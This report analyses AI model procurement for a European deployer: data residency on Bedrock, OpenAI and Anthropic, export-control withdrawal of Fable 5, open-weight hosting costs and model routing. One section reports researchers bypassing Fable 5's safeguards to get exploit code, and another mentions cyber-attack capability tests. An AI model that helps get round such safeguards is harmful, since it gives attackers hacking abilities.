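AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud on 15 January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes it as physically and logically separate from the company's other regions. According to cloudonaut's field report *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, it consists of one region in Brandenburg with its own login and domain-name systems. German companies own the infrastructure and employ the staff, who must live in the EU. An advisory board of five EU citizens, at least two of them unconnected to Amazon, has a legal duty to act in the sovereign cloud's interest. Customers in the EU still sign their contract with AWS's existing Luxembourg company.

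Supporters argue that local staff could refuse an order from Amazon's headquarters. InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) quotes one online commenter who suggests that Amazon could then tell the US government that its European employees won't break EU law. Sceptics reply that AWS could disguise its commands to local employees or temporarily send Americans to Europe. They also note that US courts can require a parent company to produce data held by its subsidiaries.

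Amazon still owns all of the German company behind the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. In The Register's *AWS parades orgs that took up its offer for Euro Sovereign Cloud*, Forrester analyst Dario Maisto says the company offers "a certain level of legal insulation" but that American ownership limits its immunity. Mobile Europe's *AWS sets up European Sovereign Cloud company* concludes that the outcome depends on how courts interpret ownership and control, and contrasts AWS with European-owned clouds such as OVHcloud and Open Telekom Cloud. European-owned clouds may also be subject to the CLOUD Act, which AWS notes applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States. Deutsche Telekom, for example, owns Open Telekom Cloud and also controls T-Mobile US.

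The French company Thales is trying another arrangement, in which a German company will run Google's cloud software on its own dedicated machines. Google then wouldn't control the data if it were ordered to hand it over, though the German service would still depend on Google for its software.

AWS's technical barriers are a stronger argument than its company structure. AWS says it can respond to a legal request only if it is technically able to. *AWS Sovereign Cloud* (Fröhlich and Söldner) reports that the company promises a model-serving system, Mantle, in which staff can never see prompts or answers. If that is true, European staff would have nothing to hand over. But AWS writes the software, so customers have to trust that no update will let staff read the text.

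For most companies, the limited choice of models is a bigger obstacle than the legal doubt. In early November 2026, AWS's *Regional availability by models* listed only two models in the sovereign region, Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite. AWS had announced in May that Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI would follow in the coming months, but the November list included none of them and no Claude models.

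### What the main providers offer

These terms applied in late 2026.

| | Storage | Processing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ten regions | United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates | 10% extra for models released since 5 March 2026 |
| Anthropic's own interface | United States | United States only, or anywhere | 10% extra for US-only processing on Claude 4.6 and later |
| Amazon Bedrock | Logs stay in the region that the customer calls | One region, one geography or worldwide | No surcharge for routing; some models cost less with worldwide routing |

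OpenAI first offered local data storage in Europe, and *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) shows that it added storage in nine more places that October. It still doesn't promise to run the model locally in the UK, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea or Australia, yet the surcharge seems to apply there too. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI lists only three models for local processing, the newest of which is GPT-5.6 Luna.

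The subscription company can't keep its promise if it uses Anthropic's own interface. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists only "us" and "global" for processing, and only "us" for storage. The same limits seem to apply to Claude Platform on AWS, so buying Claude through AWS doesn't by itself guarantee European processing. The company would need Amazon Bedrock or the Google-run version on Google Cloud. It is unclear whether Microsoft Foundry offers European service, because a table in Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* marks it as "Coming soon", while the text below the table includes Foundry among the European options.

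Bedrock lets a company choose which AWS regions can process its requests. In-Region routing keeps a request in the region that the company calls. Geographic routing lets AWS send it to any of several regions in an area such as the EU, and global routing lets AWS send it to any supported commercial region in the world. A prefix such as "eu." or "global." on the model's name in the company's code sets the limit. A programmer who changes that prefix can break the company's promise about where data is processed, so the company should also block global routing in its access rules.

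The table shows where customers calling from Europe could use some of the models on Bedrock in early November.

| Model | Within a single European region | EU routing | Global routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | London | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | London, Ireland, Stockholm | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None | No | Yes |
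| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model | Frankfurt, Ireland, London, Milan, Stockholm | No | No |

Providers also define "Europe" differently. OpenAI's European region covers the European Economic Area and Switzerland but not the UK. AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* explains that requests from an EU region stay in the EU, while requests from London or Zurich can run either there or in the EU. To add regions, AWS creates a new EU routing profile under a new name instead of changing an existing one, so the list of possible locations can't grow without the customer's knowledge. The subscription company should word its own promise just as precisely.

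### How the requirement narrows the other choices

The surcharge is usually the smallest cost. If model A costs 5 cents per enquiry and the company handles 100,000 enquiries a month, a 10% surcharge adds $500 to a $5,000 bill. If the requirement forces the company to use a model whose resolution rate is one percentage point lower, staff have to handle another 1,000 enquiries a month at $6 each, which adds $6,000.

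Requiring processing in Europe can also rule out the faster tiers. OpenAI doesn't offer Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra there, and it limits Ultrafast for that model to US or global processing. GPT-6.1 Sol is available in Europe with both. OpenAI's documentation is less clear about GPT-6 Astra on the standard tier. It includes the model in its general list for data residency, but omits it from the sentence naming the GPT-6 models that support Europe on that tier. A buyer should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it will run the model in Europe.

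Restricting requests to one region also reduces the available capacity. When that region is full, requests have to wait or they fail, whereas global routing can send them to idle chips anywhere. AWS sets separate usage limits for each region and advises most customers to let it route their requests across several.

A company that wants a backup model in Europe may need a second contract. It has to buy Claude through a cloud provider, because Anthropic's own interface has no European option. It has to buy GPT-6.1 Sol directly from OpenAI, because Bedrock offers that model to European customers only with global routing. A company that used Bedrock for both models would break its promise to keep processing in Europe whenever it switched to GPT-6.1 Sol.

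### A company that needed London

AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock*, published in August 2026, describes an organisation that wanted its engineers to use Claude Code. Its compliance team required prompts, answers and all processing in between to stay in AWS's London region, and calling the service from London wasn't enough to meet that requirement.

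AWS first tried Mantle, its newer way of serving Claude. Mantle could keep requests within Ireland, Stockholm or any of five regions outside Europe. From London, however, it offered only EU or global routing, and EU routing could have sent the engineers' code to Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris. The older Bedrock interface could keep requests in London, but only for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Customers in Ireland could already use Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 within their region.

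The older interface also didn't accept direct calls to these models. Each request had to go through an inference profile, a named setting that specifies where Bedrock may run it. All the ready-made profiles could send requests to other regions, so AWS created two that pointed only to the models in London and added an access rule that limited the engineers to those two profiles in London. AWS estimates that the profiles took about five extra minutes per model family, so having to use older models was a much bigger drawback than the setup.

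AWS recommends proving compliance by checking that every logged request names London, that the logs of all other regions are empty, and that every refused request came from a deliberate test. But Bedrock logs a request in the region that received it, even when it runs the model elsewhere, so a request that arrived in London and ran in Frankfurt would pass the first two checks. The access rule should have blocked such a request, but an auditor who wants proof should also check the "inferenceRegion" log field, which records where the model ran.

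The organisation and AWS both have their headquarters in the United States, so processing in London gave the organisation little protection against US orders, though it did meet the organisation's own compliance rule. The loss in model quality was temporary, since AWS offered Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 within London by early November. A customer restricted to London would have gone straight from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, missing the three versions in between.

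### Data outside the regional promise

OpenAI's regional commitment covers customer content, mainly prompts, answers and files. It doesn't cover what OpenAI calls system data, which includes account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. If an engineer at the subscription company pastes a failed conversation into a support ticket, a customer's name and bill may leave Europe.

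System data also includes the schema for structured outputs, a template that lists the fields the model should fill in. A field called "cancellation date" reveals nothing about a customer, but if the company's software builds a template for each customer and lists that person's account names as the permitted values, the template contains personal data that the regional promise doesn't cover.

Connected tools have their own rules on data location and retention, so an outside address checker or debugging service can send a customer's details abroad even if the model runs only in Europe. In regions where OpenAI offers only storage, caching a prompt for longer may also store it temporarily in another country.

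## Models delayed, restricted or withdrawn by country

Sometimes a whole country has to wait for a model, or loses one that its companies already use.

### How often Europe has had to wait

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each case, and tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases, which apparently count the EU and the UK separately, mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

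Data-protection law seems to have been the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies train models on personal data, and it held back images, audio and live video more than text. The UK has similar laws, so the researchers suspect that the EU's higher figure is due to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU, the highest share of the four companies, so the combined rate for the other three must be below 11%.

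Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans to use Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model of its time, in the web app. Developers in the EU and the US got API access at the same time, so the delay didn't affect companies deploying the model through the API. But the study can understate the wait for companies that require processing in Europe, which Anthropic's own API still doesn't offer.

Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. They think companies may have become better at compliance and keener to sell everywhere, or regulators may have made the rules clearer. The causes are uncertain because the researchers relied on public sources, and a company that blames regulation for a delay may also be short of chips. The study leaves out European and Chinese developers.

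The study can't show how the EU's AI Act affects releases. The act's provisions on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they overlap with only ten of the study's 96 months, and regulators could not start enforcing them until August 2026. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering a law to ease data rules for AI developers, while a review of copyright law could make releases harder.

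The biggest restriction since May came from the US government, and the GovAI study suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere.

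Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) told customers all its other models would stay available.

On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Those organisations' foreign employees were also covered, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly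 as possible.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, or some 430 hours. By comparison, the Claude API's ordinary failures totalled 20.5 hours in the 90 days to late April. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols and report malicious activity.

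### Why the government and Anthropic disagree

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it lists, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling commercial models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases.

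Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the procedure did not require them to.

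Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. The tests can't show that the safeguards keeping Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the general public would have withstood the next attempt. It would be reasonable to worry about that, but Kessler gave the committee no test results, so outsiders can't judge whether the worry justified an immediate worldwide order. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

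Commerce had often sent private letters of this kind before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually require a licence to sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's essay casts doubt on whether using a model online is an export at all, because the user sees only answers and never the model's parameters. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, but deployers could not have waited for a court to settle the question.

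### What deployers lost

One customer, Legion, sued the US government over losing access to Fable 5. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company's complaint of 23 June, in which Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and described engineers left without work. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The model became available again eight days after Legion sued.

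These are a plaintiff's claims. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so finished products probably depended on it very little, although engineers who had started writing code with it would have noticed at once. There is little evidence of wider damage, perhaps because most companies had not yet switched to it. A company that rolled out new versions in the stages described earlier would still have been running its first tests.

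Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the filter blocks. A software team that went back to Fable 5 on 1 July would have had to repeat its tests, even though the model's name was the same.

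### Approved customers and government review

Providers offer some models only to organisations they have vetted. The GovAI researchers list Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples from early 2026. A company in a country that the provider serves may still not get such a model. The company's nationality can matter too. When Mythos 5 returned to listed American organisations in late June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its foreign partners.

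The US government also reviews some models before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up this voluntary review. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

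OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites a report that the administration cleared the general release on 8 July. Most companies could therefore use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 for a few days at the end of June, though they could still use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

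The executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is still a licensing system because companies saw what happened to Anthropic. In testimony that gives this argument some support, Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

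CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in mid-October which models the rules cover and whether developers may share models under review with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent. A deployer can't tell how long a review will delay a particular model, so it should not promise customers a fixed date for a feature that depends on that model.

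### Rules about countries and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither includes mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country it doesn't serve. If a Chinese group bought 60% of the subscription company, the company would lose access to Claude even if its offices, customers and data stayed in Europe.

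Open-weight models can also be restricted by region. Meta's 2024 licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images grants no rights to companies whose main place of business is in the EU. These companies could download the files but had no permission to use them.

Governments also restrict foreign models. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and a few days later Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices. The Italian order concerned DeepSeek's own service, so it did not obviously apply to an Italian company running a downloaded copy on its own machines. The Australian ban did not apply to private companies. A deployer therefore has to check whom an order binds and whether it covers the service, the model or both.

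Governments sometimes restrict domestic providers too. Bove reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A company that sells to the Pentagon may need a model other than Claude for that work.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

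A provider can also hold models back from every country at once. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Customers keep their current models, but those counting on the next one to fix a weakness have no release date to plan for.

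The pause could last longer if critics' proposals are adopted. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

### Preparing for a withdrawal

The June case shows which precautions work against an order of that kind. The table covers a product that relied on Fable 5.

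| Precaution | Would it have kept the product running? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tested older Claude model | Yes | The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| A tested GPT-5.5 | Yes | The order applied only to Anthropic |
| Fable 5 from a second cloud provider | No | The cloud platforms lost the model too |
| Processing in Europe | No | The order covered foreign users wherever the model ran |
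| Records of users' nationality | No | Anthropic cut off American users as well |

An older model from the same provider is usually the easiest to keep ready, because it needs the fewest changes to prompts and tools. Suppose the subscription company's new model resolves 94% of enquiries and its older one 92%. The company handles about 60,000 enquiries in 18 days, so switching to the older model would leave staff with 1,200 more enquiries, at a cost of $7,200. With no replacement model, staff would have 56,400 more, which would cost about $338,000 if the company could find enough people.

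The company should choose a new backup model before the provider retires the old one. It should also make the switch automatic, because its staff may not be watching when a model becomes unavailable. They probably weren't when Anthropic received the June order, at 23:21 on a Friday in Central Europe.

An older Claude model would not help if a government or Anthropic cut off a whole country's access to Claude. The company would then need a model from another developer. An OpenAI model would work if Anthropic's own rules caused the cutoff, but a US government order could cover both developers.

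Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises Anthropic's customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Nationality records would not have restored access at any stage in June, because Anthropic first shut out everyone, then readmitted listed organisations together with their foreign staff, and finally readmitted everybody. Such records might help under a future order, but the GDPR requires a specific purpose for collecting personal data, and preparing for an order that may never come is a weak purpose. American employment law also limits how far companies may treat workers differently because of their citizenship. A company should therefore record nationality only if a lawyer has confirmed that it needs the information and may collect it.

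Companies can more easily justify recording the country people connect from, because providers' rules depend on it. It is a poor guide to nationality, since a Canadian working in Ohio connects from the United States. Most companies need only a list of the countries where staff, contractors and customers use the system, rather than a record for each person.

A contract can't oblige a provider to break an export order, so Legion's claimed right to Fable 5 was of little use while the order stood. It may be more useful to negotiate a clause that lets the deployer spend prepaid money on another model, or leave without penalty, if the named model is unavailable for more than two weeks. A company that buys finished AI tools should also ask each vendor what would replace the model its tool uses, because tools from different vendors may stop working at the same time if they rely on the same model.

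## Running open-weight models and dividing work among several models

No provider can withdraw a model that the subscription company runs on its own machines, and the model's parameters stay the same until someone replaces them. The company also chooses which country the machines are in. Customers' messages can stay on those machines, which became more attractive after the dispute over retention for Fable 5. Basu and Staron (2026), in *Security in a Workflow*, used open-weight models to find and repair software flaws, partly because security practitioners had told them about being wary of sending source code to hosted models.

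In return, the company takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. It has to buy or rent chips, deal with failures at night, patch the software that serves the model, and test the assistant after each patch. It also needs its own filters against misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that people can remove such safeguards once the weights are public. Lawyers also need to check the model's licence, because some licences restrict commercial use.

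Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. In its survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common difficulties were computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and hosting complexity (23%). Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, concludes that the problem is tooling rather than capability. The survey may understate capability problems, since teams with the hardest tasks may have chosen closed models from the start. Compliance ranks high even though privacy is a common reason to run a model locally, perhaps because companies that do so must produce their own audit evidence.

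### How far behind the best open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index of overall capability. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first reached its score. Kimi was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so estimates made just after a release are the lowest.

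Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, while CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The two used different tests, and CAISI assessed only one model, which may not have been the best open-weight model at the time. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

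Deployers care more about whether an open-weight model can do a particular job than about how many months it trails closed models. *BioStudyBench* tested whether models could analyse data from biomedical research and reach the published result. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) covers writing rules that detect cyberattacks, and *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) covers images and video. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on attacking a simulated company network. For each test, the table compares a leading open-weight model with a leading closed one, except that the closed figure for the network attack is an average of several models.

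| Task | Open-weight | Closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects in images | 87.0 | 81.6 | *VANTAGE-Bench* |
| Writing attack-detection rules | 0.90 | 0.91 | *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* |
| Carrying out tasks in a computer terminal | 88.3 | 88.8 | Mozilla |
| Analysing biomedical data | 81% | 95% | *BioStudyBench* (2026) |
| Attacking a network, steps reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |
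| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | 41% | 89% | Mozilla |

None of these tests includes Kimi K3.1 Pro or the newest closed models, and most of the figures Mozilla collected come from the models' vendors. The biomedical test has only 25 tasks, so a 13-point gap is about three tasks. Averages can also mislead, because some open-weight models do better than some closed ones. The four closed models averaged 89% on the biomedical tasks and the four open-weight models 70%, but the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 81%, while OpenAI's small closed model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 75%.

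The largest gaps in the table are in long attacks and very long texts, neither of which a billing assistant has to handle. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the customer-support software company DevRev, cited its own benchmark in telling Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that open-weight and frontier models are almost equally accurate on enterprise tasks. *Archi* (2026) gives more independent evidence from an assistant for staff of the CMS physics experiment. The assistant's best locally run Qwen model scored lower than GPT-5.5 with human judges but matched GPT-5.3, which was then about four months old.

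A company may not be able to afford the hardware that the best open-weight models need. According to Mozilla, the best model that would fit on one server in September scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' main index, and the best that would fit on one chip scored 23 points below. A company with a single chip should expect to lag by much more than Raschka's figure of 93 days.

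A model with good scores may also perform worse on the company's own machines. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained on programming sessions in which the code was always in a folder called "/workspace". When the developers tested the model with the code elsewhere, it kept looking in "/workspace" and its pass rate fell by 40%. They varied the folders in later training, but a deployer should still test a model in the set-up where it will run.

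### Paying someone else to run the model

The company can also use an open-weight model through one of the many hosts that run such models on their own machines and charge by the token. In August 2026 Mistral AI (2026), a French developer, announced that its platform would offer Z.ai's GLM-5.2 under the same regional controls and service commitments as its own models. The customer's text goes to Mistral's service, not Z.ai's, and the customer can choose to have it processed in Europe or the United States, although Mistral allows limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region.

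A company that pays a host to run an open-weight model avoids idle chips and night shifts, but its text leaves its own machines. The host sets the retention terms, can change the serving software, and may have compressed the model, so results can differ between two hosts selling the same model under the same name. Unlike a customer of a closed model, the company can leave its host and keep the model. For example, Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level. A customer using one of its open-weight models could look for a cheaper host or download the weights.

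### When running the model yourself saves money

Running a model has a fixed monthly cost, mainly for machines and staff, and a variable cost that rises with use, such as electricity. It becomes cheaper than a hosted service above this volume:

monthly token volume = fixed monthly cost / (hosted price per token − own variable cost per token).

Suppose a server costs the subscription company $10,000 a month and the staff time to run it another $10,000. The server's variable cost is $0.20 per million tokens, and a hosted model costs $3 per million, counting input and output together. These figures are illustrative, though $3 is close to what model A costs in the earlier examples. The break-even volume is $20,000 / $2.80 per million tokens, or about 7.1 billion tokens a month. The company's 100,000 enquiries, with five model calls of 3,300 tokens each, use 1.65 billion.

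| Illustrative case | Break-even tokens per month | Enquiries per month |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model at $3 per million | 7.1 billion | 433,000 |
| The company also needs a second server for busy hours | 10.7 billion | 649,000 |
| A third party hosts the same open-weight model at $1 per million | 25 billion | 1.5 million |

The last row is the fairest cost comparison because both options use the same model. Comparing a self-run open-weight model with an expensive closed one mixes the saving from using a cheaper model with the saving from owning the machines. The company can get the saving from a cheaper model without owning machines, by paying a host to run the open-weight model.

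A small loss of quality can wipe out the saving. At $3 per million tokens, the company saves at most 4.6 cents per enquiry by running its own model, before fixed costs. If the share of enquiries that model resolves is one percentage point lower, and each failure costs $6 for staff to handle, the company loses an average of 6 cents per enquiry and can't break even at any volume.

Idle hardware raises the cost of each token because the company pays for a server by the hour, whether or not anyone uses it. At the company's volume of 1.65 billion tokens, its own service costs $12.32 per million, four times the hosted price. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the effect on rented H100 chips, which cost $6.98 an hour each. With the small Llama 3.1 8B model, a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request per second and $0.31 at full load.

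At the heaviest load Patil tested, one request in a hundred waited more than 7.4 seconds for its first token, which customers would not tolerate. Patil then looked for the heaviest tested load at which 99% of first tokens arrived within 300 milliseconds and later tokens also arrived fast enough. Across six combinations of model and numerical precision, meeting these limits raised the cost by 13% to 91% over the lowest possible cost.

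The subscription company's half a million calls a month average about one every five seconds, well below Patil's lightest load. One H100 would cost it about $5,000 a month, as much as its entire bill for model A, before it paid anyone to maintain the chip. Patil tested old, small models with caching turned off, so the exact costs won't carry over to a modern set-up. Idle time should still raise the cost per request, because the rent is the same however few requests arrive. In *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, Patil advises considering self-hosting for steady, heavy workloads and paying by the token for light or irregular ones. The company could also use the chip to summarise old enquiries on quiet nights, but only if it has enough of them.

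Earlier estimates were more favourable to self-hosting. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how long various models would take to pay for their hardware. A small model on a $2,000 chip took 2.3 months compared with GPT-5, while Kimi-K2, on $240,000 of chips, took almost six years. They assumed that the chips run at full capacity throughout working hours and left out staff and maintenance costs. At a tenth of that use, even the small model would take about two years, and by then the company would probably want a better one. For most companies, then, privacy and control are better reasons than price to run their own model.

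### Sending each request to a suitable model

The company can use different models for different tasks. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey use both open and closed models, and price is one reason to do so. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that one provider's most expensive model can cost ten to a hundred times as much as its cheapest, though the two often handle easy requests equally well. Dhruv Amin, whose company builds an app-making tool, told Gillin that firms using frontier models for everything are spending far more than they need to.

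The simplest router follows fixed rules. For example, the company could send anything about a customer's health to a model on its own server and everything else to model A. These rules work best when they depend on facts the software already has, such as which form the customer filled in. They can also assign each stage of a job to a different model. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* found that different models did best at different stages of building a detection rule, and proposes routing by stage as the next step.

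A learned router predicts which model will do best on each request. To train one, the company runs a few thousand past enquiries through every candidate and records the results and costs. When a new enquiry arrives, a simple router finds the most similar old ones and sees which models handled them well. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, describe the general aim as maximising

expected quality − λ × cost,

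where λ sets how much quality the deployer will give up to save money. If quality means the chance of success and a failure costs $6, λ is 1/6 per dollar. Suppose a small model costs half a cent per enquiry and model A costs 5 cents. Model A is then worth using whenever it is at least 0.75 percentage points more likely to succeed. Few routers can predict success that precisely for a single enquiry, so when mistakes are expensive the company should send doubtful cases to the better model.

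In a cascade, the small model tries first and the large one takes over if the answer looks doubtful. The expected cost is

small model's cost + escalated share × large model's cost.

If a small model costs 1 unit per request and a large one costs 10, a cascade that tries the small model first and escalates 30% of requests costs an average of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units, compared with 10 for always using the large model. A perfect predictor that sent the same 30% straight to the large model would cost 3.7, so trying the small model first on those requests adds only 0.3 units to the average.

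Trying a small model first and escalating some requests to a large one can add long delays, because escalated requests wait for both models. If the small model takes one second and the large one four, escalated customers wait five seconds, plus any time spent checking the first answer. The average wait falls from four seconds to 2.2, but nearly a third of customers wait longer than they would have with the large model alone. The company also can't stream the small model's answer before deciding whether to keep it. It must make that decision before the small model uses the billing system, since escalating a request won't undo a wrong cancellation.

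### What routing experiments have found

Feng and colleagues tested learned routers with 18 candidate models on nearly 4,800 tasks, including general knowledge, mathematics, programming and long conversations. The routers scored 14.6% better than the best single model in relative terms, equivalent to going from 70% to about 80%. This was partly because smaller models correctly answered many questions that the largest one got wrong. No router was best in every setting, and simpler designs did better when budgets were tight. Routers that split a request into parts and consulted several models often added cost without improving the answer.

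That gain may not carry over to a company whose main model is better than its others at almost everything. In the experiment, the largest model was the most expensive but its performance was mediocre, so a router had plenty of room to improve on it.

*SeLMRoute* (2026) used a stronger set of 13 flagship models and about 12,400 questions. GPT-5 was the best single model, and the router was more accurate than GPT-5 in every split of the data. The paper treats cost savings as a separate result, and a buyer should too, because a router may improve accuracy by choosing expensive models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how much a router would improve on a current model.

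*Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) cites an estimate that routing can save more than $150,000 a year at 100,000 queries a day, or about 0.4 cents per query. The paper argues that models with one to four billion parameters may now be good enough to do the routing, which would add little cost or delay. Most of the evidence comes from test questions with known answers, so a company has to test whether its customers' enquiries are as easy to sort.

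### How routing goes wrong

A cascade's most expensive mistakes are wrong answers that look right, because it never escalates them. If a small model costs half a cent per enquiry and model A costs 5 cents, a cascade that escalates 30% of enquiries costs 2 cents per enquiry and saves the subscription company $3,000 a month. An additional 500 failures at $6 each, or 0.7% of the 70,000 enquiries the small model handles alone, would cancel the saving. The company can estimate this error rate by also running a random sample of those enquiries through model A and having staff review the cases where the two models disagree. For cancellations, it can check the billing system instead of relying on the small model's confidence.

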